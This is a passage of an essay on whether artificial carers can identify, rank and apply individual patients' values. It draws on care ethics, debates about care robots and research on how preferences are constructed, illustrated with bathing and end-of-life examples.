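# Whether artificial carers can infer a patient's values

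## Fitting care to one person

Individualised care fits its aims and manner to what a particular patient needs and values now. Block, Madrigal and Roberts (2024), in *Residents' Perspectives on Preferences*, describe offering choice and accommodating preferences as fundamental to person-centred care in nursing homes, and report that difficulty doing so is widespread. AI systems have begun to do some of the work of human carers, such as giving reminders, holding conversations, answering medical questions and raising alarms. An artificial carer is an AI system, with or without a body, that takes over one or more functions of a human carer. Whether it can give individualised care depends largely on whether it can work out what a patient values, which is hard even in routine care such as bathing.

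Suppose two residents in a nursing home need a bath. Mrs Novak and Mr Reid are both unsteady on their feet, and both have skin that breaks down if it isn't kept clean. Mrs Novak wants to wash alone and in quiet. Mr Reid wants help, and wants to talk about football during the bath. A carer who gives them both the same brisk, friendly, fully assisted bath meets their physical needs but cares well only for Mr Reid.

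Some nursing-home residents are content in their own company and do not want to mix, and staff have to accept this, according to a staff member in *Promoting resident thriving in nursing homes*, a qualitative study from 2024. *Testing a Preference Tool in Different Care Settings in Germany* (Bergmann, Stacke and colleagues, 2021) piloted a questionnaire on everyday preferences with 48 older adults. It found that preferences about body care mattered in nursing homes, while social contact, eating and drinking mattered to people receiving care at home. A nursing home can use this finding to decide that bathing deserves attention, but a carer cannot learn from it which residents want to be left alone.

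Poorly fitted care can also mean that the person isn't washed at all. *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals*, a 2025 synthesis of research on dementia care, drew on 49 sources and 15 interviews. It suggests that people feel more comfortable and are more likely to accept help when a carer puts their experience first, for instance by adapting to their preferences. This explanation combines many kinds of evidence and has no measured effect size, but it matches what carers report. Care ethics, the tradition in moral philosophy that starts from relationships of dependence and attention to a particular person, goes further and treats the fit as part of what makes care good.

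### Identifying, ranking and applying

The carer has to work out what Mrs Novak values, meaning what she holds important across many choices, and not just note what she asks for in one. "I want to wash alone" could come from modesty, pride in doing things for herself, a dislike of noise, or one bad morning with a rough member of staff. If the reason is modesty, she may welcome a female carer behind a curtain. If it is independence, she needs a handrail and a long-handled sponge instead.

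Mrs Novak also wants to avoid another fall, because the last one kept her out of the garden for a month. On a wet floor, that conflicts with her wish to wash alone, so the carer has to rank the two. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) reviews a study in which Kim and colleagues asked caregivers and medical staff about a similar conflict. An older adult needs a system that detects falls in the bathroom, but the system uses a camera and the older adult wants privacy. The medical staff worried about dignity and wanted to respect a request to stop filming, while the caregivers thought they needed to watch to do their job. Both groups were ranking values on someone else's behalf, and they ranked them differently.

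Knowing a patient's values narrows a carer's options but doesn't determine what it should do in a particular situation. Suppose the carer has correctly inferred that Mrs Novak prizes independence above almost everything, but would give some of it up to avoid a fall. On Tuesday she has started a new tablet and looks pale. Her priorities don't settle whether the carer should stay outside with the door ajar, sit in the room facing the wall, or suggest washing at the basin that day.

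General guidance can't fully specify how to care for one person. *Caregiver-reported good practices and their associations with care-recipient condition in dementia care*, a text-mining study from January 2026, extracted 79 items of good practice from carers' reports. For bathing and dressing, these include setting up handrails, checking the water temperature, matching the person's pace and not forcing someone who refuses. Handrails suit nearly everyone, but the right pace depends on the person, so a carer has to work it out separately for Mrs Novak and Mr Reid.

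### What the patient can still tell the carer

How hard this is depends on what the patient can express. Mrs Novak may be able to explain what she wants. A few years later, with dementia, she may be able to express only part of it. She might push a hand away or say "no people", and she might be clear in the morning but confused by four o'clock. After a severe stroke, she may not be able to say anything.

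Even a patient who can speak freely may not volunteer much. Block and colleagues interviewed 11 nursing-home residents about how they make their preferences known, and the answers ranged from voicing strong preferences to deferring. A carer who assumes that residents who defer have no preferences will misunderstand them. Preferences also change, so the staff in *Promoting resident thriving in nursing homes* kept asking over weeks, months and years. Staff did not always like the answers, and when a resident wanted to stay in bed for days, they looked for alternatives to offer.

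When a patient can say only part of what they want, carers interpret behaviour as well as words. *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals*, a 2022 study of personal care in advanced dementia, describes carers who changed how they washed someone, or left a task undone, after asking themselves whether it really mattered. One family told staff to let a man grow a beard because shaving distressed him. Carers who adapted in this way often relied on what they already knew of the person's preferences, so a newcomer would have had less information. Refusals can also be hard to interpret. If Mrs Novak pushes a carer's hand away, this may be a symptom to work around or a decision to say no. In *Clean, Pleasant, Governed*, Morris, McCloskey and colleagues (2026) examine *Bathing Without a Battle*, a widely used training video for dementia care, and argue that its assumptions about bathing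 and refusal have had too little scrutiny.

For decisions about treatment, clinicians use a more formal idea. Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, a 2026 guide for investigators, breaks it into four abilities:

- comprehension, which is grasping what the information means;
- appreciation, which is seeing that the information applies to oneself;
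- reasoning, which is weighing one option against another;
- choice, which is communicating a decision consistently.

The guide uses a drug trial to distinguish comprehension from appreciation. A person who comprehends randomisation may compare it to flipping a coin, while one who appreciates it can add that they themselves might get the placebo.

Whether a patient has capacity depends on the decision and the time, so a diagnosis does not settle it. *Admission to intensive care*, a 2026 article on very old patients, notes that capacity fluctuates in critical illness, that people with mild to moderate cognitive impairment may still be able to take part in decisions about the goals of treatment, and that a conscious patient may lack capacity. It also lists measures that can help patients take part in decisions again, including pain relief, sleep and help with poor hearing or sight. The capacity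 required also depends on the stakes. In the consent guide's example, a person may be able to consent to a single interview but not to a randomised trial. By the same reasoning, Mrs Novak could lack the capacity to decide about surgery and still be the best person to decide about her bath.

When a patient lacks capacity, a surrogate decides for them. *Get Well Enough to Make the Right Decision for Themselves*, a 2025 study of clinicians in mental health care, lists the possible surrogates, which vary by jurisdiction: a relative, someone holding a power of attorney, a court-appointed person, a public guardian or a tribunal. It also describes a continuum from the patient deciding with support to a third party deciding for them.

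Surrogates use one of two standards. Substituted judgment asks them to decide as the patient would have, and best interests asks them to choose whatever most promotes the patient's overall well-being. As *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* explains, a best-interests decision need not be the one the person would have made, and the standard can apply to someone who never had capacity. Confusingly, the study of mental health clinicians uses "substituted decision making" to mean nearly the opposite of substituted judgment, namely decisions in a person's objective medical best interests. Preferences matter under both standards. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, note that people often treat respect for someone's preferences as strong evidence of their well-being, or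 even as part of it.

Patients can also record the treatment they would want later in an advance directive, made while they still have capacity. Advance care planning is the wider process of talking with relatives and clinicians about values and future care, and it may or may not produce a directive. Refolo and colleagues observe that most people never write a directive and that existing ones often fail to address the situation that arises. They add that surrogates often misjudge what the patient would have wanted, and usually have to decide quickly and under strain. Proposals to predict patients' choices by machine respond to these problems. Wishes about everyday care are even less likely to be recorded, since a document about resuscitation is unlikely to mention who should be in the room at bath time.

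### Artificial carers in late 2026

Many of the newer artificial carers run on a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of data, such as nursing notes or one patient's letters and emails. It changes the model's parameters, whereas giving the model information during a conversation does not.

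Care robots are the most visible kind of artificial carer and so far among the most limited. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026), a University of New Hampshire laboratory has placed a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 with Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old man with dementia and a brain injury, and his wife Brenda. The robot follows a set protocol of exercise videos, reminders about meals and medicine, and washing prompts that start only after Brian goes into the bathroom. Brian says he could not remember to wash his face and armpits, and that the prompts "kind of set me free almost". Brenda can now leave the flat to buy groceries. This is a real gain in independence, but people identified and ranked Brian's values when they set the protocol. The robot applies those values only in a narrow way, mostly by timing its prompts.

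Caregivers seem comfortable with roughly that division of labour. Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, asked 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or assist with mobility. Respondents were generally positive, and more so about logistics and heavy physical work than about tasks that need intensive personal interaction. Bathing a patient involves both heavy physical work and intensive personal interaction.

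The Star's *'They said AI saved me'* (2026) describes Talking Buddy, a South Korean voice agent that phones tens of thousands of older people who live alone, for two to five minutes at a time. It refers back to earlier calls (it asked one woman how she was recovering from surgery) and has flagged hundreds of emergencies. It has also cut people off mid-sentence and once promised bags of rice that nobody had authorised. The service collects plenty of what people say about themselves, but humans still do some of the interpreting. A supervisor explains that when an older person says "I'm so weak I'm ready to die", it is often a figure of speech, and the system does not always recognise this. Social workers monitor all the calls and ring back, and often find the person perfectly cheerful.

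Companion devices offer another way to personalise care. The Straits Times' *AI dolls bring comfort to lonely seniors in ageing South Korea* reports that about 14,500 of the South Korean firm Hyodol's talking dolls are in use, by the company's count, some of them in nursing homes. The doll converses using ChatGPT and also follows scripts that the company's head wrote after interviewing older people. Its designers made it behave like a dependent grandchild because many older Koreans have spent their lives providing for a family. Bang Chun-ja, who is 78, prefers her doll to people. But the designers had chosen its character to suit a generation before Bang received it. Mr Reid might be delighted with the same doll, but Mrs Novak probably wouldn't use it.

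General-purpose chatbots reach far more people than any of these. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. Since July 2026, users in the United States have been able to connect their medical records for ChatGPT to consult during a conversation. OpenAI states that it does not train its foundation models on those records, so ChatGPT tailors its answers using information supplied at the time, not through fine-tuning on the patient. Medical records also contain little about a patient's values. Mrs Novak's would show that she fell, but probably not why she wants the door closed.

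Decision-support models assist professionals rather than patients. In November 2026, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* announced improved clinical answers and agents that operate healthcare software on a worker's behalf. Such a model may never interact with the patient, so it depends on information from the clinician or the record.

### Two cautions about the evidence

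Most studies test only one part of a carer, either a predictor that guesses a treatment choice, a questioner that draws out values, or an adviser that comments on a written case. Hardly any follow a system as it identifies, ranks and applies the same patient's values. Doing one of these well does not mean doing the others well. A model could name all of Mrs Novak's values and still leave her to wash alone on the morning she is dizzy. Some of the best-known proposals went years without a working system. In March 2025, Refolo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no functional prototype that could predict patients' preferences in clinical practice.

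Most studies also used models that newer ones have since replaced. In July 2026 OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol its strongest model yet for health and said that every GPT-5.6 model had beaten GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of difficult health tasks. By December the company had newer models. A result therefore means little without its date and the name of the model. An old failure may show only that an old model was weak, but some failures have nothing to do with the model's strength. If nobody recorded why Mrs Novak wants to wash alone, a better model working from the same file will still have to guess.

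## Why care ethics holds that good care is settled in practice

Care ethics began as a criticism of moral theories built on general rules. In *In a Different Voice* (1982), the psychologist Carol Gilligan objected that a scale of moral development placed reasoning from abstract principles at the top and undervalued people who approached moral problems by asking who depended on whom and what each of them needed. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* quotes an interview in which Gilligan states the starting premise of care ethics, that "the human condition is one of connectedness or interdependence". If she is right, helping someone wash is as much a moral matter as keeping a promise.

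In *Caring* (1984), the philosopher Nel Noddings held that the carer first attends to the other person receptively, taking in how things are for them before deciding what to do, and then puts the other's aims ahead of the carer's own. A carer attending in this way would notice that Mrs Novak tenses up when the taps run, rather than arrive with a plan for a cheerful bath. Noddings also thought that caring is incomplete until the other person receives it and responds in some way.

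Joan Tronto, a political theorist, extended care ethics beyond the family to institutions and politics. Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care*, set out her four phases of care, each with its own ethical element:

- attentiveness, which is noticing a need and judging whether to meet it;
- responsibility, which is taking on the job of meeting it;
- competence, which is doing the work well enough that it helps;
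- responsiveness, which is finding out how the person received the care and what they need next.

Care ethics holds that good intentions don't excuse bad care, and Tronto treats ignoring others as "a form of moral evil". Her elements of care also underlie care-centred value-sensitive design, a method for designing care robots.

### Choice and care

The Dutch philosopher Annemarie Mol reached a similar view by watching diabetes treatment in a hospital outpatient clinic. *The Logic of Care* (Mol, 2008) contrasts two ways of organising treatment. In a logic of choice, the professional supplies facts, the patient weighs them against their own values and decides, and they act only after that decision. In a logic of care, professionals and patients work out what to do by trying something, seeing what happens and adjusting it.

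Mol describes a discussion between ethicists and psychiatrists about a patient on a psychiatric ward who does not want to get up. Most of the ethicists thought he should be free to stay in bed, since he harmed nobody. Another wondered whether he was well enough to choose. A retired professor of psychotherapy said that on a properly staffed ward he would send a nurse to sit by the bed and ask why. Perhaps the man's wife was not coming that afternoon, or he feared he would never leave. On this view, offering him the choice of staying in bed neglects him as much as forcing him to get up does.

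In diabetes care, the right answer for a patient may not exist in advance. A clinical trial can establish that keeping blood sugar low reduces later complications, but not whether the effort is worth it for one person. Mol describes an elderly man who is used to eating at half past five and no longer goes on holiday, because the tour bus reaches the hotel at eight. His wishes matter but can't decide everything, since what he wants most is not to have diabetes. Mol writes that what leads to a better life "is not given before the act", and the people involved have to establish it as they go.

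### The argument in four steps

Mol and Tronto were not writing about AI, but their ideas support an argument about artificial carers:

1. Good care answers to a particular person's needs as they are now.
2. No principle fixed beforehand determines when, how and how much to help that person.
3. So the carer has to settle what is good while caring.
4. So an artificial carer has to do this too, or it does not give good care.

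Each step is open to challenge, and the later ones hold only in a weaker form.

### Partiality and paternalism

Critics of care ethics worry that close attention to one person is unfair to others. If a carer gives Mrs Novak forty minutes because she needs a slow, quiet bath, Mr Reid has to wait. Attention also tends to go to whoever asks for it. Mol reports surveys suggesting that only about half of Dutch people with type 2 diabetes had been diagnosed, partly because many never went to a doctor. Mol also admits that clinics can do little for people who don't come. In a nursing home, the same tendency would favour Mr Reid, who is talkative.

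This objection shows that good care also requires a fair way of dividing time between patients. But good care still requires the carer to respond to what Mrs Novak needs during the minutes she gets.

Paternalism is a harder objection to answer. Attentiveness, in Tronto's sense, requires carers to identify someone's real needs, which gives them power over people who may disagree about what those needs are. In *Health Care, Capabilities, and AI Assistive Technologies*, Coeckelbergh (2009) judges care by what it enables people to do. He sees the same danger in his own theory, since carers could use it to justify acting in someone's best interest without their consent. He replies that carers must balance the theory against other principles, and that paternalism can sometimes be justified, for instance when a patient can't plan their own life.

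The nurse at the bedside has not forced anyone, but friendly questions can turn into pressure, and Mol gives no rule for telling when they have. A nurse eventually has to leave for the next patient, while a machine could keep coaxing all morning. So anyone who builds an artificial carer on Mol's model still needs a firm rule about accepting a refusal, and that rule has to come from outside the logic of care.

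### What principles can fix in advance

Principlism, the approach to medical ethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made standard, rests on four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. A principlist can reply that much is settled before any carer enters the bathroom. The water must not scald. Carers must not wash someone who has the capacity to refuse and does so. Mr Reid must not get extra staff time for being charming. These rules are correct, and an artificial carer that reconsidered each morning whether to use scalding water would be dangerous.

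Coeckelbergh accepts that such principles rule out wrongs, but thinks they give little positive guidance. He compares them to the Ten Commandments, which forbid certain acts without describing a good life. He repeats in a later paper, *Artificial agents, good care, and modernity* (2015), that bioethical principles and professional codes "mainly set negative moral limits".

To describe good care in positive terms, Coeckelbergh's 2009 paper uses the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten human capabilities, which include bodily health, emotional attachment, play, living with others and control over one's environment. Good care restores or maintains these up to some threshold. But someone still has to decide in each case what a capability means for the patient, whether the care supports it and whether it does so enough. Coeckelbergh leaves those decisions to the people involved. A carer who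 applied "living with others" directly from the list might press company on Mrs Novak, who is happy alone.

A principlist could give the better reply that "Ask the patient, and do what they say unless it is dangerous" is also a rule fixed beforehand, and it appears to cover when, how and how much to help. It may be all a carer needs with Mrs Novak on a morning when she is lucid. It works less well if she defers to whoever is in the room, can't answer, or has never thought about the question. The carer must also decide how often to ask, because answering ten questions during a bath is itself a burden.

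Principles therefore leave some questions of good care to be settled in practice, though they leave far less open about the water temperature of a bath than about its pace and company. This claim is weaker than the one in the second step, but it is enough for the argument to continue.

The same feature makes care ethics awkward for engineers. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* argues that the theory is a poor fit for regulating care robots, partly because its founders offered it as a starting point for theorising, not as something ready to apply. This is a fair practical complaint, since a designer can't derive a specification from Tronto's four elements and an evaluator can't easily say when a machine has satisfied them. But anyone who thinks that good care is settled in practice should expect this difficulty.

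### Rules that suit most people

A carer who follows good general rules may also serve most patients well. Suppose a bathing routine suits eighteen of twenty residents. A carer who sticks to it could easily do better overall than one who improvises for each resident and often misreads them. The argument from care ethics has to allow for this possibility, since carers do misread people.

Mol's own material gives the objection some support. People with diabetes tend to settle into habits because deciding afresh at every meal is exhausting. They might eat their evening meal by half past six, or have two sandwiches at lunch on weekdays and three before football on Saturday. But they find these routines by experimenting with their own lives, so the routines already fit them, at least until something changes. The bathing routine came from elsewhere, and the two residents it doesn't suit will get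 poor care every week unless somebody notices.

So a carer can rely on rules and habits, as long as it notices when one no longer fits the person and can then work out what to do instead. This weaker version of the third step is much more plausible.

Mol treats care as the work of a team that includes professionals, patients, relatives, drugs and machines, with tasks moving between them. Nurses inject a newly diagnosed patient's insulin until the patient learns to do it or a pump takes over. The pump can be part of excellent care without settling what is good for the patient. By the same reasoning, the robot that prompts Brian Marquis to wash can contribute to good care while his wife and the researchers decide what the prompts should be.

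An artificial carer has to settle what good care is only to the extent that it takes over the part of care in which people would otherwise settle it. If people check on the patient often and can change what the machine does, they can still settle it themselves. If the machine bathes Mrs Novak every day and nobody looks in, only the machine can detect that she has started to dread it.

Field studies of robots are consistent with this view. Yuan and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of humanoid robots in residential aged care, published up to March 2022. They found that the robots could not match human carers' attentiveness and sometimes added to staff workload, and concluded that good care depended on collaboration between carers, robots and designers. The studies are too old to show what a robot running on a current language model can notice. They do show that people still did much of the caring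 after a robot arrived, which testing the robot alone would not reveal.

### Whether care requires feeling

Many objections to artificial carers rest on a different claim, that real care requires feeling. *In the hands of machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) argues that sometimes the only fitting response to another person's suffering is to acknowledge that we share the same frailties, as when a friend's pain moves us to tears. A robot that doesn't age, fall ill or die cannot respond in this way. Sparrow and Sparrow infer that people who feel cared for by robots are mostly deluded about what the robots are, and that setting out to produce this delusion wrongs them even if it makes them happy. They ask readers to imagine a care home where robots wash, feed, monitor and entertain the residents, and expect readers to recoil.

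This claim is independent of the argument that good care is settled in practice. A son who loves Mrs Novak might still misjudge what she needs, chatting all through her bath because he would hate to wash in silence himself. A tired agency nurse who feels very little might judge it well, noticing that she relaxes when the radio goes off and leaving it off.

Sparrow and Sparrow do connect the two at one point, when they say that no set of algorithms could fully specify what it is to be a real friend. This resembles the claim that no principle fixes good care beforehand. The argument was stronger against the robots of 2006, whose makers had to program many responses by hand. A language model is still an algorithm, but nobody has to write out its responses in advance, so a lack of complete rules no longer shows that a machine can't respond suitably. Their point about shared frailty doesn't depend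 on how the machine works, so it still stands.

Coeckelbergh replies that if good care required deep feeling, much of the care that humans give now would fall short. A lot of care work is routine, staff have too many patients to engage personally with each one, and professional standards often require some emotional distance. He argues that the fault would lie with how societies organise care, not with the technology.

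The reply works against anyone who compares machines with an ideal nurse. It doesn't show that care without feeling is good, because the hurried nurse and the machine might both fall short. Coeckelbergh accepts this and says that if our high standards are right, perhaps we should change existing practices.

Coeckelbergh then uses a thought experiment to ask whether care must be real. The philosopher Robert Nozick had imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked while they floated in a tank. Coeckelbergh's Care Experience Machine gives patients the experience of receiving all the care they need, without any human involvement. Most people would object to plugging patients in, and Coeckelbergh shares this intuition, though he finds it hard to say exactly why it would be wrong.

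He answers that care has to provide something as well as feel like care. A patient in the machine might feel rested, clean and befriended while lying unwashed and alone. The thought experiment therefore counts against judging care by the patient's experience alone, but not against a machine that actually washes the patient or helps them walk again. Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, also judges robot care by objective elements of welfare rather than by happiness. The two critics agree that a contented patient is not enough, but they differ over whether a machine can provide the rest.

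Coeckelbergh became more doubtful about that. His 2015 paper lists a significant amount of human contact and skilled know-how among the criteria of good care. Carers learn this know-how by doing, and he doubts that machines will ever have enough of it. Know-how matters for settling what is good in practice because carers rely on it when the rules don't tell them what to do.

A practical disagreement remains about how machines affect the care that staff give. Coeckelbergh suggested in 2009 that machines could take over routine tasks and leave staff more time for patients. Sparrow and Sparrow expect managers to cut staff instead, because wages are the largest cost in aged care. Hatherley (2023), in *Data over dialogue*, similarly argues against the hope that medical AI will give doctors more time for their patients. Who is right depends more on budgets than on what the machines can do.

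### Expressing care without feeling it

An expressivist account, on which a robot can express care that it does not feel, falls between these positions. Coghlan (2021), in *Robots and the Possibility of Humanistic Care*, agrees with much of what Sparrow and Sparrow say. He holds that only humans can fully give what he calls humanistic care, which involves sympathetic understanding and solidarity with a fellow mortal. But a sufficiently humanlike robot could express such care through touch, voice and posture, and a person might take comfort in that expression while knowing that the robot is a machine.

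Coghlan distinguishes expressing humanistic care from simply soothing someone. A jacket that applies gentle pressure may calm a patient, but it doesn't express sympathy. A pillow doesn't either, even if the patient vividly imagines that it does. A robot expresses humanistic care only if it behaves in ways that other people could sensibly interpret as compassionate. This allows Coghlan to answer the charge that such robots deceive patients. People take comfort from the sound of a stream without believing that it cares about them, so comfort from a robot need not rest on a false belief.

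In *Care is in the Air*, Meacham and Studley argue that care depends on an environment of care rather than on inner states, since nobody has direct access to anyone else's inner states. This environment arises when a carer attends and responds to signs of vulnerability and gives the person good reason to expect that this will continue, which a machine could in principle do. They think their view fits Tronto's attentiveness, competence and responsiveness, but admit that responsibility is a problem, because being responsible seems to require that sanctions can affect you. The easiest solution for them is to drop that requirement and rely on predictable behaviour.

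That gives up too much, because if a machine leaves Mrs Novak on a wet floor, her family will want someone to answer for what happened, and the machine's predictability won't help them. *Should Care Robots Answer* proposes a compromise in which people can demand explanations from a care robot without holding it accountable as they would a person. A human or an organisation still has to take the blame.

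Coghlan's more modest version withstands the charge of deception, at least for patients who understand what the robot is, which a patient with advanced dementia may not. The account also leaves open whether an expression of care suits the person who receives it. Revaluing Care's *Care Norms and Carebots* objects that empathy involves more than accurately predicting which emotions to show. A robot could hug Mrs Novak with apparent compassion when she wants it to leave the room.

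### The patient's reaction as a check

Carers sometimes misread what a person needs, and new needs can appear once care has begun. In Tronto's account of responsiveness, care is therefore incomplete until the carer has found out how the person received it. The carer can use the patient's reaction to check whether they understood the patient correctly. This doesn't require the carer to feel anything or to have a complete list of principles.

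Suppose an artificial carer infers that Mrs Novak wants to wash alone because she is modest, so it hangs a curtain and sends a female assistant. She is still tense, and says she can manage by herself. The carer now has reason to think she cares more about independence, and can offer a handrail and step back. If she relaxes and finishes washing, the second inference was probably closer. A carer that stopped after the first steps might have been attentive and competent, but it would not have learned that its inference was wrong.

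Machines can already do this in very simple cases. Coghlan describes a hugging robot that lets go when it detects a person beginning to pull away, which is a clear and immediate signal. But a resident who defers to staff may accept a bath she dislikes without complaint, as some of the residents in Block and colleagues' interviews might, and an artificial carer that took her silence for approval would repeat the mistake every week. To avoid this, the carer would have to look for smaller signs, such as how long she puts off the bath, or ask her at a moment when refusing is easy.

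A good reaction can mislead as well. The Care Experience Machine would get a perfect reaction from every patient, and a charming robot might get a better one than its work deserves. Reactions are also weak evidence when harm comes slowly. A person with diabetes may be happier this year with looser control of their blood sugar but have damaged eyesight many years later. The patient's reaction is probably the best evidence a carer can get about how to give a bath, but decisions with distant consequences also require medical knowledge.

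Patients also need someone to react to. Sparrow and Sparrow point out that residents talk to cleaners about how they want the furniture arranged, and that for some this is one of the few decisions left to them. A machine that takes over the cleaning needs to pick up such remarks and act on them. Even then, Sparrow and Sparrow think the resident loses something, because part of what makes a wish count is another person taking it seriously.

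## Needs, preferences, values and interests

When a patient makes a remark, an artificial carer has to work out whether it reflects a need, a preference for that evening only, or a value the patient has held for decades. Each calls for a different response, so these terms need exact definitions.

Mr Doyle is 84, has advanced bowel cancer and lives with his daughter in the house where she grew up. For two days he has drunk very little. Four things are true of him:

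- He needs fluids. A need is something a person requires in order to avoid harm or live well, whether or not they want it.
- He prefers not to drink. A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another in a given choice, in this case leaving the glass over emptying it.
- He values dying at home. A value is something a person holds important and takes as a reason for many different choices. This one has led him to turn down a hospital scan and move his bed downstairs.
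- He has an interest in being free of pain. Something is in a person's interest if their life goes better with it, even if they have never thought about it.

Freedom from pain is one of Mr Doyle's interests because it is good for him in itself. Fluids are a need because they matter only for what they do, such as keeping his head clear. A need therefore depends on medical facts and can change with them. *Assessment and maintenance of normal fluid status in older people*, a 2026 plan for a review of care-home research, notes that older people are vulnerable to dehydration but also to fluid overload, partly because more of them have heart failure. Mr Doyle needs enough to drink without having too much, and in his last days extra fluid may not help him.

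The four can also conflict. If he doesn't drink tonight he may be confused by morning, and his daughter may panic and call an ambulance. He would then risk dying in hospital, so what he prefers this evening works against what he values. If his pain gets out of control at three in the morning, a hospital might relieve it sooner, which sets his interest against his value. (The philosopher Ronald Dworkin divided interests into two kinds, a distinction that matters most in dementia.)

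Researchers often use "preference" more loosely. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for anything from a wish about one situation to a general value. Some studies of "preferences" have therefore measured values.

### Why a preference is weak evidence of a value

People refuse the same thing for different reasons. In a 2019 report, *Beverage Intake and Drinking Patterns*, a third of about 200 care-home residents said they did not always drink as much as they would like. Of those who explained, fourteen worried about getting to the toilet, six had no drinks available (so they hadn't refused any), five weren't interested in drinking, four disliked the drinks on offer, three forgot, and one was reluctant to ask staff. A carer could help the first group by promising to help them to the toilet, but that wouldn't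 help someone who dislikes the drinks.

Patients can also refuse hospital for different reasons. Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020), in *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, interviewed frail older people in London. One man in his late eighties wanted to stay out of hospital because he thought patients there lose their dignity and self-reliance, and because an admission upsets the whole family. A woman of about the same age was reluctant to go because she had disliked being there before. She might accept a better ward, but he might still refuse, and he might also object to care at home that kept his family up all night.

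One value can also support opposite choices. Concern for his family gave that man a reason to avoid an institution. For *Same, same, but different*, Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (2021) interviewed a Swedish participant who also didn't want to burden family, and therefore hoped for a place in a care facility. The two had different beliefs about what burdens relatives. A carer who knows the value but not the belief can't tell which choice the value supports.

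Preferences are better evidence of a patient's values when a carer sees them in situations where the possible explanations predict different choices. Suppose the carer wonders whether Mr Doyle refuses drinks because he is afraid of wetting the bed or because he is ready to die. If either motive would make him refuse an evening drink nine times in ten, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, so his refusal gives the carer no reason to favour either explanation. The carer could learn more by offering tea at ten in the morning, when his daughter can help him to the toilet. He would probably accept if he were afraid of wetting the bed, but probably not if he were ready to die.

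### Desires a person disowns

A person may wish they didn't have a certain desire, even a strong and repeated one. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt built a theory on this possibility in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

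Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand it. The doctor has a second-order desire, but no wish to act on the craving. Frankfurt then compares two addicts. The unwilling addict wants not to act on his craving but takes the drug anyway, and can sensibly say that the force moving him isn't his own. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same craving but no view about whether he should act on it.

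Suppose Mr Doyle refuses water at night because he is afraid of wetting the bed. At breakfast he is annoyed with himself, because he thinks more clearly when he drinks water and wishes fear didn't stop him drinking in the evening. His refusal is real, and a carer must not force water on him. But it is a poor guide to his values, and he might be grateful for a commode by the bed. A man who is ready to die might push the glass away in the same way and still agree with his refusal the next day.

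Pomona College teaching notes on Frankfurt's paper raise the question of why anyone should stop at second-order desires, since a person could also have desires about those. Frankfurt answered that someone who commits decisively to a desire has settled the matter at every level. A more troublesome question for a carer, also raised in the notes, is whether second-order desires are always what a person really wants. A woman whose parents taught her that complaining is weak might want morphine and wish she didn't. It isn't at all clear that this wish represents her better than her desire for relief.

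The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, discussing Frankfurt, points out that a desire may belong to someone because of its role in their life or its relation to their other desires, whether or not they freely adopted it. So besides asking the woman what she thinks of her wish for morphine, a carer can consider whether she is stoical in the rest of her life or only when a nurse is in the room.

### Preferences people construct when asked

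Frankfurt's questions presuppose that a person already has desires to endorse or disown, but psychologists have found that people often work out a preference only when someone asks for it. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews the evidence. Two equivalent ways of asking people for their preferences often produce different rankings, although theories of rational choice assume that the rankings will match, just as a pan balance and a sliding scale will both show the same object to be heavier.

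Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, in an experiment they published in 1973. They offered gamblers pairs of bets in chips worth 25 cents each. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. On average, both were worth the same:

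- safer bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 9 chips
- long shot: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9 chips

Participants first chose between a safer bet and a long shot, then named the lowest price they would accept for each. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the odds.

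The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make the effect disappear. They designed a study to address thirteen possible flaws in the earlier work, including the worry that people behave oddly around psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but patients cannot practise end-of-life decisions in that way.

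Similar reversals occur when lives are at stake. When people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

Forms can influence medical choices too. *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, a 2023 study of Chinese patients with advanced cancer, compared directives with and without a preselected goal of care. When the form preselected comfort, 32.6% of patients chose it, compared with 16.3% when it didn't. For extending life, the figures were 66% and 37.2%. The study's conclusion that these patients had no deep treatment preferences goes too far, since about two-thirds of those given the comfort default rejected it, and some who accepted it may have read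 it as medical advice.

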